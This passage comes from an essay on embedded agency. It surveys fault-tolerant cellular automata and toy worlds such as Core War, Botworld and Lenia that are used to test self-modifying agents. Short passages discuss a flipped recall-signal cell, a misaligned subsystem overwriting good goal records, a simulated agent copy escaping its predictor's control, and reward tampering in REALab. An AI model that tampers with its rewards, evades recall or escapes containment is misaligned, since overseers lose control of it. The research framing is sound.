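This design does not protect the machine against noise or let it repair the damage. Some flipped cells are harmless, but a flip in a wire can break a circuit, or send a stray pulse to the arm and make it write over working parts. A flip in the description can produce a faulty successor, and the copying stage passes the mistake on to all later generations.

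A self-reproducing automaton has many opportunities for error. Umberto Pesavento published a working version of von Neumann's design in 1995, using a slightly extended rule with 32 states. The machine's description of itself is about 145,000 cells long, and making one copy of the machine takes about 63 billion steps. If each cell had one chance in a trillion of flipping at each step, there would be about 9,000 flips in the description alone before the first copy was finished.

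### Majority votes

An automaton is fault-tolerant if it keeps working when each cell has a small chance, at every step, of entering the wrong state. (This noise changes whole cells, unlike the small shifts in voltage that limit analogue machines.) The basic method is to store information more than once. The simplest code, which Gács, in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, uses as an example, stores a bit r as (r, r, r) and reads it back by majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

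3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.0003. The first term covers the cases where exactly two copies are wrong, and the second covers the case where all three are. The vote is wrong about 34 times less often than a single copy.

This calculation assumes that the voting device never fails. If the device also errs 1% of the time, the result is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly worse than one copy with no vote. The vote must also happen often. As Gács points out, running two computers and comparing them periodically does not help, because both will probably develop faults between comparisons. Every part of the machine needs its own error correction.

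In 1956, von Neumann proposed a solution to the problem of fallible voters. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) describes how it replaces each wire in a circuit with a bundle of wires carrying the same bit. At intervals, a small circuit called a restoring organ shuffles the wires and corrects their bits. If each component fails with a small probability ε, and fewer than 5ε of the wires entering the organ are wrong, then fewer than 2ε of those leaving it are wrong. A circuit with N gates grows to a size proportional to N log N. The shuffling can connect wires any distance apart, but a cellular automaton has to correct errors using only nearby cells.

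### Toom's rule

An obvious local method to correct errors is for each cell to take the majority state among itself and its four nearest neighbours. This removes isolated errors but not a square island of them. Even a cell at the corner of the island has two neighbours in the same wrong state, so three of the five cells are wrong and the error remains. Gács explains that a large island will grow if the noise favours the wrong state.

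Andrei Toom found that a lopsided vote works much better. In Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Here is what happens to a 3 by 3 island of errors, marked #, if no new errors occur:

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4   step 5
# # #    # # .    # . .    . . .    . . .    . . .
# # #    # # #    # # .    # . .    . . .    . . .
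# # #    # # #    # # #    # # .    # . .    . . .
```

At first, only the north-eastern corner cell is corrected, because both of its voting neighbours are correct. This exposes two more cells, which are corrected at the next step, and so on. An island of any shape fits inside a triangle whose slanted side faces north-east, and that side moves inwards by one cell per step. An n by n square therefore disappears in 2n − 1 steps. Small amounts of noise slow the shrinking but do not stop it, even if every accidental flip changes a cell to the wrong value.

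Toom proved that an infinite grid following this rule can store one bit under sufficiently small noise. If it starts with every cell at 0, most cells are still 0 at any later time, and the same is true for 1. A finite grid eventually loses the bit, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the grid's width. Simulations suggest that the highest error rate the rule can tolerate is about 5%, but proofs guarantee much less. *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours* (2022) shows that this rate is at least 2.8 errors per million.

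Different rules can produce this kind of memory. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) proved that a majority vote among cells in a 3 by 3 block gives a reliable memory exactly when the set of voters does not look the same after a half turn. They also trained small neural networks to find other rules. Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced reliable memories, and none of those used a majority vote.

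An agent needs to compute as well as remember. In 1988 Peter Gács and John Reif showed how to run any one-dimensional automaton reliably in three dimensions. They replaced each cell with a plane of copies. At every step, Toom's rule corrects each plane, and then the original rule acts along each line that crosses the planes. In *A new version of Toom's proof* (2021), Gács shows that if the noise rate is below about 3 × 10⁻¹³, the chance that any given cell is wrong is at most 96 times the noise rate.

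This machine cannot be built at unlimited size because of heat. Error correction erases information, so every cell keeps producing heat, and Gács notes that each cell would need its own way to remove it.

### Gács's one-dimensional automaton

In one dimension, the shape of an island doesn't help to correct errors, because the cells around the boundary between a run of 0s and a run of 1s look the same whichever run is the error. For this and other reasons, many researchers believed the positive rates conjecture, that every one-dimensional automaton eventually loses all information about its starting state if noise can put any cell into any state.

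Gács refuted the conjecture in 1986. In his construction, the cells form groups called colonies, and each cell stores its address within its colony. Each colony simulates one cell of another automaton and uses its collective information to correct its members. The simulated cells form colonies of their own, which simulate a third automaton, and so on without end.

Each level is more reliable than the one below, because it takes roughly two separate instances of damage at one level to damage the level above. If the error rate at the bottom is ε, the rates at the next three levels are roughly ε², ε⁴ and ε⁸. If ε is one in a million, the third level up would fail about once in 10⁴⁸ opportunities. An island of errors that overwhelms one colony can still be small enough for a higher level to correct.

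The drawback of Gács's one-dimensional automaton is its extreme complexity. Each cell has a very large number of states, as Gács acknowledges, while Toom's rule needs only two. According to *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024), very few people have managed to simulate Gács's automaton on a computer. The paper's own simulation is partial and uses a version by the mathematician Lawrence Gray.

According to 行田's *Gacs' Cellular Automata*, most researchers had been trying to prove the conjecture when Gács's full account appeared in 2001. It was more than 200 pages long, and the journal published it with a 40-page reader's guide by Gray, who had refereed the paper.

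Mathematicians treat the conjecture as refuted, but they disagree about whether the refutation has to be so complicated. Toom was dissatisfied with the construction and looked for a simpler one, and Gács writes that the search is still open. The difficulty may be inherent in the problem, since every known solution for keeping one bit in one dimension uses nearly all the organisation needed for general computation.

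### Designs that pass in one world and fail in another

A proof about a successor's program covers the program as written. In Life, the program stays as written unless something collides with it. Suppose that in a noisy world, Emmy builds a successor in which one cell records whether it must obey a recall signal. If the cell has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping at each step, it has a 63% chance of flipping at least once in a million steps. If the successor instead kept three copies of the cell and reset them to their majority value without error at every step, the chance of failure over the same period would fall to about three in a million.

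This gives Emmy a reason to rewrite herself that the simplest theorem in *Understanding Trust* leaves out. Two programs may make the same choices when nothing goes wrong, but the one with spare copies will survive longer. Payoffs then depend on both the policy and how the agent stores it.

If noise changes a successor's goal, ordinary self-improvement may not correct it, because an agent with no motive to change its goal has no motive to change it back after a cell flips. Error correction therefore has to work without depending on the altered goal, as Toom's rule does by comparing cells regardless of what they encode.

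A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a forum post about tiling agents, suggests that research could assume some part of the learning algorithm is fixed, which might make trust easier to establish. This is a sensible way to avoid part of the logical problem, but in a noisy world that part would stay unchanged only if something kept repairing it.

A result from a noisy test may not hold at lower noise levels, because reliability does not always improve as noise decreases. For example, one rule found by Pajouheshgar and colleagues works as a memory only when there is some noise. Without noise, small islands of the wrong state never disappear.

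*A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (Marsan, Sablik and Törmä, 2025) gives a more dramatic example with two layers. One layer is Gács's automaton. In the other, each cell counts repeatedly from 0 to k − 1 and erases its own contents in Gács's layer whenever the count reaches 0. Errors create arrows that travel along the row and synchronise the counters they pass.

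At one noise level, new errors keep the counters out of step, so the wiped cells are scattered and Gács's layer can repair them. At much lower noise levels, the arrows synchronise long stretches of cells, which are all wiped at once. No information can cross these stretches, so the automaton loses the information about its starting state. A designer who tested it only at the higher level would wrongly expect it to work at the lower levels.

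Timing can also break a design. Cells in Life all update at once, but real components have no perfect shared clock. *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) studies rules whose cells update at independent random times. One of them comes from *Squeezing codes* (2025). With a shared clock, this rule alternately widens an island of 1s horizontally and removes its top and bottom rows until nothing is left. Chakraborty and Lee proved that it still preserves a bit in two dimensions without a shared clock, but its three-dimensional version is unstable. They also found a rule that works in both.

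They caution that long-lived patterns in Life are not evidence of robust memory. This is a serious limitation for testing successors in Life or in Botworld, a toy world whose robots can rewrite their own programs. The same limitation applies to Schaeffer's particle machinery, which depends on every particle arriving exactly on time.

### Repairing the repair machinery

Toom's rule is part of the automaton's law, so noise can change the cells but never the rule that corrects them. An engineer usually has to build error correction out of ordinary parts, and noise can damage those parts too. In Gács's one-dimensional automaton the rule is also fixed, but the colonies and their addresses exist only as patterns in the cells, so noise can damage them. *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (Gacs, 1989) calls keeping this structure intact the dominant problem in the one-dimensional construction.

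To repair damage to a colony's structure, the automaton removes cells that no longer fit and rebuilds them from neighbouring colonies. This helps only if the automaton correctly identifies which cells are out of place. The design must prevent a damaged region from replacing its healthy neighbours.

Each repair system is another subsystem for an embedded agent to check. A simple local vote adds little risk because it does no planning and reads only a few cells. A more capable repair system could correct more complicated damage, but it could also do harm in more ways. If the agent found such a system by searching through programs, the system could even have an aim of its own.

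### Hardware faults and misalignment

Calling every hardware fault "misalignment" can be misleading. In subsystem alignment, the worrying part is an optimizer that competently pursues the wrong goal. A flipped cell has no goal and does not search for weaknesses in the agent's defences. Redundancy is effective against independent faults, but three copies of the program whose goal is to keep the pump running will all vote to keep it on, even if this floods the greenhouse.

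The fault-tolerance theorems allow for very harmful noise, which Gács treats as the work of an adversary with limited power. For any n chosen cells at a given time, the chance that all of them fail must be at most εⁿ, but the faults may depend on one another and on what has happened before. The faults are transient, meaning they change a cell's state but not its rule.

A misaligned subsystem need not stay within that limit, because it can act at every step and copies of it can all fail in the same situation. A proof that an agent survives random faults therefore does not show whether the agent can control such a subsystem.

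The two problems overlap when a fault changes the stored goal of a part that can pursue the new one. The cause is an ordinary hardware error, which a vote could have corrected early on. Once the part starts acting on the new goal, it may copy that goal over the remaining good records, and later errors are then no longer independent.

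## Toy automata built to test embedded agents

Most of the automata discussed so far came from mathematics or physics, and their inventors were not thinking about agents. A few people have built or proposed worlds for agents, so that anyone can run a dilemma, or a design for handling it, as a program.

### Core War

A. K. Dewdney introduced Core War to readers of *Scientific American* in May 1984. A later *Computer Recreations* column by Dewdney describes the game's arena as an array of several thousand memory locations whose last address is next to the first. Players write programs, called warriors, in a simple language called Redcode.

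The usual arena has 8,000 slots, each holding one instruction. A warrior is a sequence of instructions with a pointer to the one it will run next, and the warriors take turns running one instruction. Code and data share the same memory, so a warrior can copy or overwrite anything, including itself. A warrior loses a pointer when that pointer reaches a DAT instruction, and it loses the match when it has no pointers left. Some warriors scatter DATs blindly, some fill the arena with copies of themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking.

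A Core War warrior has no input channel and gets information about its world only by comparing the contents of memory slots and jumping to different instructions depending on the result. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, calls the game a successful model of nearly fully embedded agents. The embedding is incomplete because the pointer belongs to the virtual machine, not the memory. Miles also objects that Core War has only one goal, so there is little for an agent to learn.

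In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote warriors and repeatedly modified them, and the researchers kept the versions that fought best. Without this selection, the model's warriors each beat 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors on average. The researchers then evolved a separate warrior against each human-written opponent. Together, these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the 294, but each specialist alone beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

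Requiring each new warrior to fight its predecessors as well produced more general warriors. In 96 such runs, the warriors gradually improved against 317 human-written opponents they had not trained against. Their behaviour also became more alike across runs, although their code did not. The specialists matter more for testing agents, because a designer who had tried each one only against its training opponent would have greatly overestimated it.

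### Botworld

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein built Botworld in 2014 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to study agents that modify themselves. Botworld is a grid in which each cell is either a wall or a square, and a square can contain any number of robots and items. Each robot carries a register machine, a small computer whose memory consists of numbered registers.

At each step, the world reads a command from every robot's output register, resolves conflicts, and moves robots and items. It then writes a description of what happened in the square into the robots' input registers and runs their machines for a limited number of ticks. Robots can pick up items, take one another apart, and build new robots from the parts. They can also inspect another robot to read the exact contents of its registers.

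When others can inspect an agent's program, the program matters as well as the agent's actions. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a robot that looks for a provably good action, assuming it can do as well as any other program by taking the same actions. A second robot reads the first robot's registers and rewards it only if its program is "do nothing ever". The first robot cannot earn this reward just by doing nothing, because it would still be running a different program. Pepper, in *Environments for Empirical Embedded Agency Research @ IC Workshop*, is interested in related games in which success depends on revealing one's internal state to an opponent.

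*Exploring Botworld* describes several ready-made games, including a prisoner's dilemma that lasts one step. Each player has a home square with one robot, which carries an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other. At the end, each player scores the items carried by robots in their home square. If both robots cross to the other square, each player gets $2, and if both stay, each gets $1. If only one crosses, its player gets nothing and the other gets $3.

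MIRI's *New Report* lists concreteness among Botworld's main benefits because a fully specified game can show exactly where a theory of agents fails. Botworld is less suitable for running sophisticated agents. Its basic programming language has four instructions, and a robot that reasoned about its world would first need a description of Botworld's laws in that language. *Exploring Botworld* therefore treats Botworld as a tool for explaining ideas, not as a competition.

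### A twin prisoner's dilemma on a circular tape

lemonhope's post, *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, proposes something closer to Core War. The world is a ring of memory slots. Each slot records whether it is money, whether an instruction pointer is on it, and a value. An instruction occupies three slots, one for the operation and two that point to its arguments, and a pointer moves ahead three slots unless it jumps. There are operations for copying, adding, subtracting, comparing and jumping. Two special ones, JIM and JIP, jump if a given slot contains money or a pointer. All addresses are relative, such as "five slots ahead", so no agent can know its absolute position.

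The post describes the twin prisoner's dilemma in two sentences: Omega, the predictor, copies one agent to two places, and left means defect while right means cooperate. The payoffs from the earlier discussion of noisy twins can complete it: $3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $5 and nothing if only one defects. On a ring of 1,000 slots, the game could run like this:

1. The environment starts with $5 for each player in closed boxes, because no operation creates money.
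2. Omega copies a 30-slot program to slots 100–129 and 600–629.
3. Two pointers wait in short loops. Omega changes a slot that both loops read, and both copies start on the same step.
4. Each copy sends its pointer to the slot just left of its program to defect, or just right of it to cooperate.
5. Omega finds the pointers with JIP and opens boxes containing the right number of dollars.

As long as the copies run in sync and see the same surroundings, they make the same move, so a program that moves right earns more.

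But the proposed update rule can break this symmetry, because agents act one after another within each step. Suppose the ring has 1,000 slots and each copy has a slot containing 1. Each copy's first instruction adds the number in that slot to the slot 500 places ahead, which is the matching slot in the other copy.

```
                        copy 1's slot    copy 2's slot
start                         1                1
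copy 1 runs its ADD           1                2
copy 2 runs its ADD           3                2
```

The copies now hold different numbers, so they can make different moves. This doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where the copies earn an average of $2.50 if one defects and the other cooperates. But it would let them win every time in a game where two copies must choose different doors, even though the world has no randomness.

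Locality would prevent this trick. The post tentatively suggests limiting relative jumps to about 100 slots. If the same limit applied to reading and writing, no single instruction could connect slots that are 500 apart, and copies running in step would stay in step. Updating all agents simultaneously, as the Game of Life updates its cells, would also prevent it. Either way, a single Omega can still break the symmetry, because it lies in a different direction or at a different distance from each copy, and an agent that finds it can tell which copy it is.

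### Omega, the score and the agent's outline

Omega only referees the twin dilemma, but in Newcomb's problem it must also predict the agent. In lemonhope's plan, Omega copies the agent into a walled area, attaches code that returns the pointer when the agent finishes, and runs the copy. Omega then opens the appropriate box and somehow starts the real agent.

Running the copy is dangerous for Omega. The proposed instruction set has no way to create a second pointer, so Omega must lend the copy its own. If the copy loops forever or overwrites the return code, Omega never runs again. The copy might also escape or move the money. lemonhope admits to having "no idea about this part", and suggests that Omega could sit outside the universe, or that interfering with Omega could be considered against the spirit of the game.

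Omega could more safely interpret the agent's instructions one at a time, keeping its own pointer and recording their effects in a scratch area. It could stop after, say, 1,000 simulated steps. The ten turns that the post suggests giving Omega for each of the agent's might then be too few. If Omega needed 20 instructions to interpret one of the agent's, the real agent would have to wait.

Omega might be able to predict an agent's choice without running the agent. Kumar and colleagues trained a linear model to predict what share of human-written warriors a Core War program would beat or tie. Given only a numerical summary of the program's source code, the model explained 46% of the variation. Such a summary is useful for predicting average performance, but it may miss a single instruction that determines an agent's choice in one dilemma.

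In the post's scoring system, designers compete to collect dollars, and an agent's pointer absorbs any money it reaches. A commenter objected that this builds in a boundary around the agent, and lemonhope agreed that it "feels fishy". If one agent took over another's pointer, as warriors can in Core War, the captured pointer would presumably still earn money for its original owner.

lemonhope offers several alternatives. Agents could paint money in their own colour, with each piece taking paint only once, or try to collect the energy that their actions consume. The score could also be a counter inside the world that changes only when the agent collects tokens. A protected counter would make scores reliable, but it would exclude an important problem. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe a platform for studying agents that can tamper with the process that produces their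 rewards, which a protected counter makes impossible.

Another worry is that the designer sets the agent's boundary by choosing where its program starts, when finding that boundary may be the hardest part of embedded agency. lemonhope replies that the problem can still be explored fully in this world if other programs copy and use the agent's code before it runs, because the agent must then work out what has happened. This reply is only partly convincing, because that setup tests whether an agent can recognise its copies, but the rules still determine which pointer earns the score.

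The designer is also outside the world, like Alexei with his video game. lemonhope answers that designers cannot interfere once a run starts, so everything they know has to be in the program. That seems sufficient for a test, although a designer who knows the test environments can still tailor an agent to them. lemonhope therefore suggests judging agents on private environments. lemonhope thinks the most likely failure is that only automated search finds successful agents and nobody can understand them. Even then, researchers could learn something by experimenting on the agents.

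### Agents that their environment can modify

Miles starts from reinforcement learning, where an agent normally has fixed sensors and actions. In Miles's model, an agent consists of a "brain" (its learning algorithm and memory), a set of sensors and a set of actions. The world's update rule can change all three, and can create or delete agents.

Miles tested an algorithm called just-copy-it. When the agent finds something that would modify it, it creates a clone, lets the clone take the modification, and watches the clone's rewards for a fixed period, 1,000 steps in the detailed version. It then deletes the clone and makes the same change to itself only if the clone's average reward was higher than its own had been. This experiment replaces the proof that the Löbian obstacle prevents.

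One test was a 10 by 10 grid with a goal to reach and a square of "whisky", which permanently made the agent act at random 90% of the time. Over 20,000 steps, standard Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation, could not avoid the whisky. Agents using just-copy-it usually avoided it, though in one run the clone that drank it earned more by chance, and the agent copied it. Miles then added "java", which reversed the whisky's effect, and Q-learning learned to use it. But Q-learning failed after Miles added "soap", which wiped its table, including what it had learned about soap. The just-copy-it agent learned to avoid soap because soap wiped only the clone's memory.

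Miles also had agents sort files on a simulated computer, where one executable file supplied a faster sorting method and others were harmful. The cloning agent ran the useful file and avoided the harmful ones. A Q-learning agent that could run files lost its ability to sort and received no reward.

These results depend heavily on features of the world that make the agent's task easier. The agent has sensors that recognise modifications, and the rules supply a ready-made clone. Miles acknowledges that the method would fail against a change that helps for a long time and then does harm, such as a bomb with a million-step fuse.

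The model treats prediction as a sensor. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and predicts, with 98% accuracy, whether she will pay $20 for the lift once she is safe. The driver rescues her only if the prediction is that she will pay. If she values survival at $1,000,000, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.98 × $999,980, or about $980,000, compared with 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 for being someone who doesn't.

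The driver's sensor reads her brain directly, so nobody has to find a safe way to run a copy of her. But a model that allows such sensors also permits impossible worlds. In Miles's example, two agents have one sensor each, and each sensor reports the output of the other, so neither output is defined. Miles proposes limiting the computing resources of brains and sensors to exclude such cases.

### Agents found by search

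Other researchers have looked for worlds in which agents appear without anyone designing their bodies. Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life. Each cell holds a value from 0 to 1. At each step, the rule takes weighted averages of the surrounding cells, converts them into growth or decay, adds the result to the cell's value, and clips the sum to between 0 and 1.

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, searched for Lenia patterns that could travel past obstacles and stay intact. Their program chose a target position slightly beyond those it had already reached, then adjusted the starting pattern and the rule's 132 parameters to get the pattern there after 50 steps. Later targets lay among randomly placed obstacles. The patterns had no built-in sensors, so they could detect an obstacle only when it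 deformed them.

Ten searches produced 1,600 combinations of rule and starting pattern, of which 486 gave moving agents. Of these, 261 survived more than 95% of their obstacle tests, which lasted 2,000 steps. Random search, with the same total budget of 117,000 combinations, found only 30 moving agents, 20 of which passed the same survival threshold. The ten best agents also survived when cells updated at random times instead of all at once. They tolerated moderate noise in the cells but disintegrated when there was more. Hamon and colleagues published a later version in Science Advances in October 2025.

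These patterns are more robust than gliders in Life, which almost any collision destroys. But the search adjusted the world's laws along with the pattern, and a designer in real physics cannot change the laws. The patterns also have no programs or stated goals, so no one could yet test them on a twin prisoner's dilemma.

The main experiment in *Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Jyrki Alakuijala and colleagues, began with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in a language with ten instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs, ran the combined string and split it again. The string could rewrite itself as it ran. Nothing rewarded copying, yet self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of runs. They could arise even without random mutations. In another very simple language, self-copying programs were possible but never appeared,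 so whether they appear depends on the choice of instructions.

More recent projects extend both approaches. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon et al., 2025) changes Lenia's rule to conserve the total matter, which lets patterns with different rules compete for it. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* uses agents with only 44 parameters, which they pass on with random changes when they copy themselves. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life With Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu et al., 2025) uses models trained on images and text to search for lifelike behaviour in several kinds of world, including Life and Lenia.

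### Differences from physics

In this table, "noisy" means that accidents can change an agent's parts.

| World | Local | Discrete | Deterministic | Reversible | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core War | No, instructions can reach any slot | Yes | Yes, after random placement | No | No |
| Botworld | Yes | Yes, but with no limit on robots per square | Yes | No | No |
| Circular-memory proposal | Only with a limit on range | Yes | Yes | No | No |
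| Miles's test problems | No, sensors and rules can use the whole state | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Lenia | Yes | Space and time only | Yes, except in noise tests | No | In tests |
| *Computational Life* | Not in the main version | Yes | No, pairs are random | No | Optional mutations |

The entry for Botworld's determinism is based on its described rules, and the code in *Illiterate Botworld* (Soares, 2014) imports no random-number library. Botworld also violates bounded density, one of Gandy's conditions, because a single square can hold any number of robots.

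None of these worlds is reversible, so agents can erase their memories without using up any resources. None has quantum cells, so twin agents cannot share entanglement, and a predictor with enough access can copy every part of an agent perfectly.

The worlds with programmable agents also give them processors that never fail. Core War supplies the pointer, Botworld supplies the register machine, and Miles's update rule runs every brain exactly as written. A real agent's processor is made of matter that can break, and it affects its surroundings in ways its program does not specify. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of waste heat, which Botworld leaves out. Lenia's agents must maintain the machinery that keeps them going, but they cannot run a designer's program. So no world in the table tests whether an agent can reason about a successor while noise damages the hardware it reasons with.

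Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. A few lines of code could make Botworld's registers change at random, for example. But reversibility would require a different instruction set, because an agent that copies a value into an occupied slot erases the old value.
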